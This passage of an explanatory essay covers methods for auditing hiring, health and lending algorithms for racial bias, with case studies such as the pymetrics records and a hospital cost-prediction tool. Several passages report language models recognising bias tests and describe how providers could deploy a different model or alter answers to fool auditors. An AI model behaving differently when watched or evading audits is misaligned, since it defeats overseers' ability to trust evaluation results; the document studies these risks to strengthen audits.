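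### Unrealistic cases and models that recognise a test

Invented résumés tend to be tidier and more alike than real ones. An and colleagues used a standard format and brief instructions, and acknowledged that their résumés were probably simpler than real applications. This is a serious weakness, because Karvonen and Marks found that adding detail changed the result. The best remedy is to start from real applications, as Gaebler and colleagues did, and to use the company's own prompt and job description. This requires more access, and the evaluator must protect applicants' personal data.

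Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names suggesting four different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When the researchers later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

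The same models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the earlier ties are not clear evidence that the models were hiding a preference. A tie is a sensible answer when the instructions allow one and the applications are otherwise the same. The test therefore reveals little about how a model would treat applicants who differ in quality, whether or not it recognises the test.

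Testers can submit applications one at a time, or mix names across applications of different quality, so that no single request looks like an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their rankings in this way, the models described only 2% of them as tests of fairness. On a multiple-choice question, the models labeled 70% as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of sets that contained no racial contrast, so they were probably just picking a plausible option. Neither question can show whether detecting a possible test affected a model's decision.

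### Whether race can be switched

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in a 2019 article that discusses a comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy disguises himself as a white man. A matched-pair test assumes that an evaluator can change someone's race, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any difference in outcome to race. In her view, race can't be separated this way because it consists of social relations and meanings that affect how others see a person's school, neighbourhood and manner of speaking. She argues that an evaluator who strips away those relations and meanings has not isolated race.

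Suppose one of the warehouse applications lists membership of a Black professional association. If the evaluator changes the name from Jamal Jones to Greg Baker and leaves the association in, the application describes an unusual white applicant rather than the same man with one fact altered. If the evaluator removes the association, the application may lose a relevant qualification. Someone has to decide what counts as the same application. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this decision depends on a view of what race means in a society and how people ought to treat one another, and an experiment cannot provide that view.

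D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers can study the effect of *perceived* race, starting from the moment the decision-maker first perceives it. Their argument answers the usual objection that these tests do not change anybody's race. With software the change is even more clearly defined, because the name is text that the evaluator can replace exactly. If the tool passes an application under the name Greg and rejects the same application under the name Jamal, the name caused the difference.

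That reply does not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann's argument. A tool might also score Greg above Gary, and nobody would call that racial discrimination. The gap between Greg and Jamal is racial because of the social meaning of the names, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan had to ask people in Chicago what the names suggested to them.

The objection that race is more than a name seems a weak reason to ignore a gap, since an employer can hardly use it to defend a tool that rejects Jamal and accepts Greg. It is a much stronger reason to be cautious when a test finds no gap. A tool that deletes every name before scoring would pass a name test perfectly. Yet when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from their teaching applications, a simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race quite accurately from what was left, and GPT-3.5's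 pass rates for the racial groups changed relatively little.

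## Auditing the records of real decisions

A matched-pair test works by changing a signal of race, but some tools never receive one. The assessment vendor pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games, without using their names or résumés, so an evaluator can't submit the same gameplay once under the name Jamal and once under the name Greg. To find out whether such a tool passes Black applicants less often, the evaluator has to examine its decisions about real applicants.

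Records also show how large a disparity is in practice. Its size depends on who applied and on every proxy for race in their applications, including ones the evaluator would not think to test. If the records cover a long enough period, they also show what happened to people after the decision. But real applicants differ in many ways besides race, so records alone seldom show what caused a disparity.

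The evaluator first has to get the records, then link each decision to the person's race and, if possible, to a later outcome. The evaluator then chooses the *unit of analysis*, which might be a job, an employer or everyone the tool has ever scored. After that, the evaluator can compare the groups and decide which other differences between them to adjust for.

### Getting the records

Either the tool's maker or one of its customers can supply the records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues got their records from a customer, a large academic hospital that used a commercial tool to choose patients for extra care. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished, and signed no confidentiality agreement. The hospital already had its patients' self-reported race, test results and insurance claims, so the researchers could link every score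 to the patient's later health.

Bommasani and colleagues got their data from the vendor, pymetrics. Under their contract, pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but could not veto the findings. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the contract's end. Their access ended on 31 December 2025, so nobody else can check the analysis unless pymetrics agrees to share the data again. The hospital's records are also private, but Obermeyer and colleagues published their code and an artificial dataset with similar properties.

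### A tool that predicted cost instead of illness

The hospital's tool chose patients for a high-risk care management programme, which offers people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital's tool based its scores on a patient's age, sex and insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for consideration. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor whether the programme would help.

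Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients treated between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so they had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

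To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, repeating this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of those automatically flagged from 17.7% to 46.5%.

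That second figure probably overstates what a better tool could achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which a tool has to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new tools on the hospital's data. All used the same method and excluded race, and they differed only in the *label*, the outcome that the tool learns to predict. The table covers the 3% of patients to whom each tool gave the highest scores:

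| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label so that the tool predicted illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The tool became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a programme meant to help sick people.

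Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### Why the tool's own target hid the problem

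The original tool predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who checked the tool only against costs would have found it well calibrated and probably approved it.

The problem arose because the hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost on average $1,801 less a year than a white one. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poverty can still keep insured people from getting care, for instance if they lack transport or can't leave work.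 Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less.

This is label bias, which the first section illustrated with supervisors' ratings. The hospital tool's scores were calibrated across race for cost but not for illness. If each chronic condition led to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, a tool that predicted cost perfectly would give the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. A more accurate cost model therefore would not fix the problem.

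Finding label bias therefore requires a second outcome that is closer to what the decision is meant to achieve, but that outcome can also be biased. Doctors can only diagnose patients they see, so if Black patients get less care, more of their illnesses may be missing from the records, and the true gap may be larger than the study found. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results are useful partly because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although someone still has to take the measurements.

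The study covered one hospital, so its findings might have reflected local habits. The researchers contacted the system's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

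### Four million applications to one vendor

The pymetrics study covers far more decisions but has no data on later outcomes. It includes 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The employers were mostly large companies, in industries including finance, manufacturing and warehousing.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, far more than a recruiter could read, so the researchers treated applicants without a recommendation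 as rejected.

Pooled across all jobs, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white ones. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis of their own and found nothing that would call for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar pooled result, then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

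| | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the number is 29,320.

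The share of Black applications is much higher than the share of positions because the positions with adverse impact attracted more Black applicants than most positions did. Counting people instead of applications gives a third figure, 30.7%, which is the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position. Even the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, applies the 26% figure to applicants, although in the paper it refers to applications.

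Dividing the groups further made the result look worse for Black women, who sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on them. Part of the increase may come from the method, because each group's selection rate is now compared with the highest rate among more groups.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Say that a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, with these results:

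| | White applicants | White pass rate | Black applicants | Black pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 | 50% | 300 | 60% |
| Finance job | 300 | 60% | 100 | 30% |
| Both jobs | 400 | 57.5% | 400 | 52.5% |

Black applicants for the finance job pass at half the white rate, a gap far too large to be chance. Yet the pooled ratio is 0.91, because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where they pass at a slightly higher rate than white applicants. The warehouse results nearly cancel the finance job's effect on the pooled ratio, but they don't help the Black applicants who applied for the finance job.

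Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. If 20% of applicants of each race passed for the warehouse job and 60% for the finance job, the same applicants would produce a pooled pass rate of 50% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The pooled ratio would be 0.6, even though the two groups had equal pass rates within each job. This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which combining groups changes or reverses a pattern found within each of them.

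Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling across employers is a wrong, or at least incomplete, reading of American employment guidance. The Uniform Guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, and are meant to identify an employer that discriminates. The researchers compare pooling to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still select men and women at equal rates overall.

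The argument is convincing as a reading of the Guidelines. No single employer makes all the decisions in the vendor's pool, so a pooled ratio is weak evidence of whether any one employer has a problem. The Supreme Court relied on a related idea in *Connecticut v. Teal* when it refused to let a balanced final result excuse a biased step.

Testing each position separately makes real gaps harder to detect, though, because the groups are smaller. With their minimum of 30 applicants of known race, the researchers could check only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. A sensible compromise is to test each position, then combine the results within an employer or a type of job while still comparing applicants only with others who wanted the same position. Combining the raw figures instead can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In the study, only architecture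 and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, at 0.65, but positions in most of the other occupational groups also showed adverse impact.

### What the pymetrics records leave open

The vendor has not publicly disputed the findings. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

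Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, the largest gap in the data. The researchers expect this to make them undercount the positions with adverse impact, since many positions had too few applicants known to be Black to test. They are probably right about the number, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those that allowed it may differ from those that did not. The researchers did not have applicants' names, so they could not impute the missing data on race.

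A second limitation is that employers used the scores differently. Some received two grades of recommendation, and others sorted applicants into five tiers. The records don't show who got an interview or a job, so they measure the tool's recommendations rather than hiring.

The study also has no measure of job performance, so it cannot show whether the models picked better workers or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer just as well. Both questions matter in a lawsuit, but American law doesn't require that information to open an investigation. Many of the positions may not have been subject to American law, since applicants came from around the world and London was the most common city. For those positions, the four-fifths rule is only a convenient benchmark.

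The records also do not show why the disparities arose. They appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model, and an audit that it funded had reported that it does so for seven of them. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in *Q&A* (2026), an interview by Smith, that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pump up balloons that may pop, and she noted that people who have been poor may approach risk differently. The models also learn from each client's existing employees, who may not be very diverse.

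### The same applicant at several employers

The records track applicants across employers, so they can show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, but that is only about 20 of roughly 520 people.

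Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers relying on one vendor. Some companies shared a model, so an applicant received the same score from each. For comparison, the researchers examined the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, and found that the rejections followed the pattern expected if each company had decided independently.

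Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. A weak candidate would often be rejected by several employers even if every recruiter decided alone. The pymetrics records contain no independent measure of ability, so they cannot be used to separate its effect from that of a shared vendor.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 passed at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated people applying to positions related to their real choices, an applicant had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of failing at all of them below 0.1%. Ten applications would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. If a group has lower pass rates across many of these models,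 its members will need to send more applications than others to reach a recruiter.

### Which differences to adjust for

When records suggest discrimination, the accused can reply that the groups differed in some relevant way. The evaluator can answer by comparing only people who are alike in that respect, usually with a *regression*, a statistical model that estimates the effect of race while holding other factors fixed. Choosing which factors to hold fixed is the hard part.

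American mortgages have been the subject of a long dispute over this choice. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report applicants' race and income, but for decades lenders did not have to report credit histories. Data for 1990 showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants more than twice as often as white ones. Lenders said the missing information could explain the gap. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then asked local lenders for 38 more facts about each application, including debts and credit history. In their sample, lenders refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Adjusting for the new information cut the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8.

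The argument resumed in 2021, when Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the newsroom The Markup analysed more than two million applications from 2019. They adjusted for 17 factors and reported that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. By then lenders had to give credit scores to the government, but the government left them out of the public data to protect privacy. Lenders' trade associations objected that no analysis without credit scores could be trusted.

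Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, economists in the Federal Reserve System, used the confidential version of the data. Credit scores, debts and other measures of risk accounted for most of the gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Some of the rest seemed to come from risks the data did not record.

The lenders were therefore right that the missing scores mattered a great deal. An *omitted variable* can create a gap in approval rates. For example, a lender might approve 90% of applicants with high credit scores and 50% of those with low ones, whatever their race. If 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants had high scores, it would approve 82% of white applicants and 70% of Black ones. An evaluator without the scores would find a 12-point gap, which would disappear after adjusting for them.

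If we replace "high score" with "lives in a rich neighbourhood" and keep every other number the same, adjusting for neighbourhood still removes the whole gap, even though this lender is practising something like redlining. Jongbin Jung and colleagues call this *included-variable bias*, because the evaluator has adjusted for a factor that is part of the problem.

The right adjustment depends on the question. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, so it makes sense to test for it by adjusting for everything else the lender considered, even neighbourhood. To test for disparate impact, the evaluator should adjust only for factors that the lender can justify. Jung and colleagues suggest using past repayments to estimate each applicant's risk, then comparing applicants with equal risk. Neighbourhood then affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts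 default.

Even a factor that predicts the outcome may reflect earlier discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of previous offences, which partly reflect whom the police chose to watch. Adjusting for them would hide the effect of that policing. It is also a mistake to adjust for the tool's own output. If the warehouse company compared Black and white applicants with equal screening scores, it might learn that its recruiters were fair, but it would be assuming that the screening tool was fair too. Bhutta and colleagues found that automated underwriting software, which doesn't use race, approved minority applicants less often. Comparing only applicants who received the same recommendation from that software would hide this gap.

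Evaluators should probably publish the raw gap first, then show how it changes as they control for each factor. Readers who doubt that a factor is legitimate can see how much the result depends on it.

### People who were turned away

In the hospital study, the researchers could see how sick patients became even when the tool did not select them, because the hospital kept recording their health. Few audits have this advantage. The selected patients posed a smaller problem, because extra care might have improved their health and made them look less needy than they were. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

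Employers have no record of how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job, and lenders have no record of whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

In the earlier warehouse example, the gap in false negative rates was visible only because the company hired all 250 applicants for a trial. In reality, it would have hired only from those who passed. The two groups did almost equally well among those applicants, so the tool would appear to treat them equally. The company's records would not show that 15 of the Black applicants the tool rejected were good workers.

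Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 31 Black applicants the tool rejected might have been good. The false negative rate for Black applicants could therefore be anything from 0% to 67%. For white applicants, the range is 0% to 56%.

If a recruiter noticed something in an interview that nobody wrote down, auditors can't fill the gap by assuming that rejected applicants would have done as well as accepted ones with similar files. They also can't assume this where the tool rejected everyone of a certain type, since no similar people were accepted.

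The best solution is to let some people through at random. Bana told Smith that employers should ideally do this with a subset of applicants and see how they fare. An average pymetrics position rejected about 1,000 applications, so admitting a random tenth would provide about 100 outcomes, each representing ten rejected people. The company would have to spend time on applicants scored poorly by its tool, and a lender would lose money on some of the loans. A small employer sampling a tenth of 31 people would get only about three outcomes, too few to learn much from.

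Sometimes an institution's normal procedures provide a natural substitute. In New York City, courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used outcomes from lenient judges' cases to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released. They concluded that differences in the risk of misconduct did not explain about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants. The method needs decision-makers who differ in leniency, so it is of little use where a single tool applies the same threshold to everyone.

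### When success rates mislead

Another approach, the *outcome test*, uses only the people who were accepted and compares the later outcomes of each group. The reasoning is that if a lender holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, the Black applicants it accepts should default less often than the white applicants it accepts.

The economist Gary Becker made this argument in 1993 against the Boston mortgage study, which covered refusals but not defaults. James Berkovec and colleagues then found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers on federally insured loans. By Becker's reasoning, that finding would be evidence against the claim that lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard.

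The reasoning is sound for the last person whom the lender accepts, but the available figures are usually averages over everyone accepted. Consider a lender that plainly discriminates, accepting white applicants with up to a 9% risk of default but refusing Black applicants above 6%:

| | 1,000 white applicants | 1,000 Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of default | 900, all accepted | None |
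| 6% risk of default | None | 500, all accepted |
| 9% risk of default | 100, all accepted | 500, all refused |
| Average default rate among those accepted | 1.8% | 6.0% |

The lender refuses 500 Black applicants whom it would have accepted if they were white. The outcome test wrongly suggests that it favours Black applicants, because those it accepts default more than three times as often as the white applicants it accepts. The average default rate is low for white borrowers because most of them were not close to the limit. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*.

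The test can also indicate discrimination where there is none. If most Black applicants were very safe and most white applicants were close to the risk limit, a lender with one standard for everyone would see fewer defaults among its Black borrowers and appear to discriminate against them. The test can also miss discrimination when the outcome measure is itself biased. If supervisors underrate Black employees and a hiring tool applies a higher standard to Black applicants, the Black and white applicants who are hired may still receive equal ratings.

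Auditors can test for bias by comparing people near the threshold for a decision. When humans decide, nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, so Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed a statistical model that estimates it from, for example, how often police search drivers and how often those searches succeed. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers.

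The task is easier with software because the records usually contain the score. The warehouse company could look at the workers who only just passed. If the Black workers in that group did clearly better at the job than the white ones, Black applicants in effect had to meet a higher standard, even though the passing score was the same for everyone. The company would need many workers with scores close to the threshold, and a measure of their work that did not depend on a biased supervisor.

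## How an audit can miss bias or be made easy to pass

In 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an independent audit of pymetrics, that the company's software applied the four-fifths rule as promised. Bommasani and colleagues later went through the company's records and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions. Both findings can be true because the audit examined the check that pymetrics runs on each model before release, which uses a test group from the company's own database, while the later study looked at the people who applied.

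### The client helps choose the questions

Pymetrics and Northeastern University signed a contract in March 2020 that limited the audit to five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or gender as an input?
- Could bad data from a client get a biased model past the check?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data, such as filling in missing values, distort the check?

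The auditors read the code for seven completed models. Pymetrics picked five at random from recent work and added a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias check. The auditors focused mostly on the seventh, for which pymetrics supplied full data. They also fed the software deliberately skewed data, but no biased model passed the check. The code did not stop employees from uploading an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

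The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test intersectional groups. They also did not examine the yearly checks that pymetrics says it runs on real applicants, or whether the games predict job performance. At least two of these omissions mattered. Only the yearly checks could have revealed a disparity among the people who applied for a particular job. And the later study found that adverse impact affected a larger share of applications from Black women than from Black applicants as a whole. Pymetrics had been interested in testing intersectional groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognise could have exposed it to lawsuits.

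Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees co-authored the paper, but the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results. To protect their independence, the auditors took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* contrasts this with an audit of another hiring vendor, HireVue, by the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Brookings points out that ORCAA depended on clients like HireVue for its income, while the academics had other support. That dependence gives an auditor an obvious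 incentive to go easy on clients, though two cases can't prove that money made the difference.

Brookings recommends that auditors be paid before results are available, have no other financial ties to the client, and test a random sample of its models, stratified by type if necessary. These are good rules, but a client could still agree only to questions it expects to pass. It would be safer for a regulator to set a minimum list of questions and for auditors to publish what each audit left out.

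### When the system has the wrong purpose

Even an auditor with complete freedom usually takes the system's purpose for granted. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) give the example of the hospital tool that predicted medical costs, which was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They somewhat overstate how much a better target would have helped, because they cite the result of swapping patients according to their actual illnesses, not the smaller improvement Obermeyer and colleagues got by training a tool to predict illness.

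Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They answer the objection that auditors should not make policy by arguing that the choice of objective is already a policy, and that the audit should make it visible so that others can challenge it. Their requirement to name and justify each proxy is probably the most useful part for a test of racial bias. It would have forced someone at the hospital to explain why cost was a good measure of need.

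### Where audits don't look

Audits also concentrate on a few kinds of decision, such as hiring and criminal justice. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias in everyday situations instead. The researchers turned activities from a US government time-use survey into situations with two reasonable options. The language model GPT-5.4 then played 20 characters from each social group in each situation.

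They found 506 situations, across all 17 survey categories, in which the characters' choices differed significantly by race, gender identity or political ideology. Twenty of these situations offered a formal and an informal option, such as reserving childcare through an online portal or by texting the provider. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. An AI assistant that assumed a Native American or Pacific Islander user preferred the informal option could leave that person with fewer records to support a complaint or refund request.

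The number 506 does not measure how common such gaps are, because the researchers rewrote situations up to three times if no gap appeared and did not correct for the repeated tests. Playing a character is also different from acting for a real user.

The researchers then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases and asked which deserved an AI-bias review more. The size of a racial gap had almost no relation to the priority participants gave it. Participants often accepted a stereotype because they found it believable, and some objected when a result contradicted one. One called it "delusional" that many Latino Americans would seek help from the police. Crowds can therefore point auditors to neglected areas, but they judge poorly which biases are harmless. Alexander and colleagues recommend recruiting people from the groups concerned and recording disagreements as well as the overall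 ranking.

### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only submit cases and see the results. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Grey-box* access gives a partial view of the model. *Outside-the-box* access covers material such as source code, documentation and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and having the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

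An evaluator who can only query the warehouse company's tool could find that it rejects Jamal and accepts an otherwise identical Greg. If the evaluator also sees scores, a smaller test may be enough, because a name can lower an applicant's score by four points without changing the decision. Neither queries nor scores would reveal that the tool learned from biased supervisors' ratings, so the evaluator would need the documentation or training data to find that out. The Northeastern auditors used source code to confirm that pymetrics models did not take race as an input. But code and documents may not match the version in use, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats access to the trained model as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

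A company might also limit access to past decisions by providing only the counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts to investigate the tax authority's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. In simulations, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (*Access Denied*, 2025) found that counts from more than 5,000 people remained accurate even with enough added noise to give strong privacy. But an auditor who has only totals can't regroup the decisions, so a figure pooled across jobs may hide a disparity within one of them.

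Individual records solve that problem if there are enough of them. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending and flagged Black people 7 percentage points more often than white people. More than 10% of samples with 1,000 records, and 25% of those with 500, showed the wrong racial group being flagged more often. Those figures seem high, since sampling error alone should reverse the result about 1% of the time with 1,000 records and 5% with 500. The rest probably comes from how the simulation resampled its data. Either way, a company that hands over a few hundred records may look cooperative while leaving the auditor unable to tell which group is worse off.

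### Getting more from fewer queries

Outsiders often have to pay for each query or can send only a limited number. *Active sampling* reduces the number they need by using the answers so far to choose the next cases. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) describe such a method for systems that return scores in *Audit Me If You Can*.

The evaluator starts with a large pool of cases whose groups and right answers are known, and submits a small, balanced batch to the system. The evaluator then trains two small models to imitate the system. Both must roughly reproduce the scores seen so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The system's true gap should lie between these two. The evaluator next submits the cases on which the two models disagree most, because those answers will narrow the range fastest, and repeats the training and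 querying until the range is narrow enough.

The gap here is a difference in *AUC*, the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In a test on a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling, balanced by group, needed 5,956. In a test of how well GPT-4.1-mini inferred men's and women's occupations from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748.

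The second result is less impressive than it looks because the true gaps there were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could hide the smallest of them entirely. The method also did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 or so queries, and it takes a lot of computing power. It seems most useful for an evaluator who can run several hundred queries but not several thousand.

### When the auditor sees a different system

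A company could show an auditor a fair model and then deploy a different one, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Theorists usually assume that the deployed model must give the same answers as the audited one on the cases the auditor tested, because the auditor could submit those cases again.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing queries protects against such a switch better than random sampling. Auditors can therefore rely on active sampling to reduce the number of queries only if the company is honest.

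Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room a limited audit leaves. In the worst case, a company can widen the gap in selection rates after the audit by at least:

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

Here *N* is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, *B* is the number of cases the auditor checks, and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose a tool accepts half of 1,000 white applicants and half of 1,000 Black applicants. Accepting any of the 500 rejected white applicants or rejecting any of the 500 accepted Black applicants would widen the gap, so *N* is 1,000. An audit of 200 cases allows a gap of 80 percentage points, and an audit of 800 still allows one of 20.

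This calculation is very pessimistic. A tool that reversed all those decisions would be nearly useless for hiring, and when Verma and colleagues experimented with ordinary models, the gap widened by less than the formula allows. Most of the disparities described so far also arose without any deception. But the result means that a certificate based on a few hundred queries offers little protection against a company determined to cheat.

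A company could also leave its model alone and alter the answers it gives the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes including some queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If a company altered 5% of its answers at random, 50 such queries would catch at least one altered answer 92% of the time. The paper also describes a protocol that prevents the company from tailoring its changes to the audit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that picks the sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data are not fair. The auditor should therefore draw the sample and make it large.

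The Northeastern auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics, but they assumed that the code and data they received matched what the company used. Watching an employee build and release a model gave them some reassurance. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith, and recommends requiring companies to keep the versions they deploy. An auditor could then run past applications through the audited version and check whether it reproduces the decisions people received.

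### After the audit

An honest audit can still be a poor guide to a model's later results. Pymetrics checks its models on a group that usually includes more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each racial group. Most of these people had applied for other jobs. Suppose a model passes 50% of the white people in that group and 45% of the Black people, a ratio of 0.90. If the white applicants for one finance job resemble the firm's current staff more closely, 60% of them might pass. With the Black pass rate still at 45%, the ratio would fall to 0.75.

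Employers may also use a different threshold from the ones tested. Pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, but clients could ask for other cut-offs. The model that the auditors studied most closely met the four-fifths rule up to the 80th percentile. An employer who wanted only the top 5% of applicants would need a cut-off at the 95th percentile, where the audit did not establish that the model met the rule. Different inputs can matter just as much. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's details to a prompt, large racial gaps appeared.

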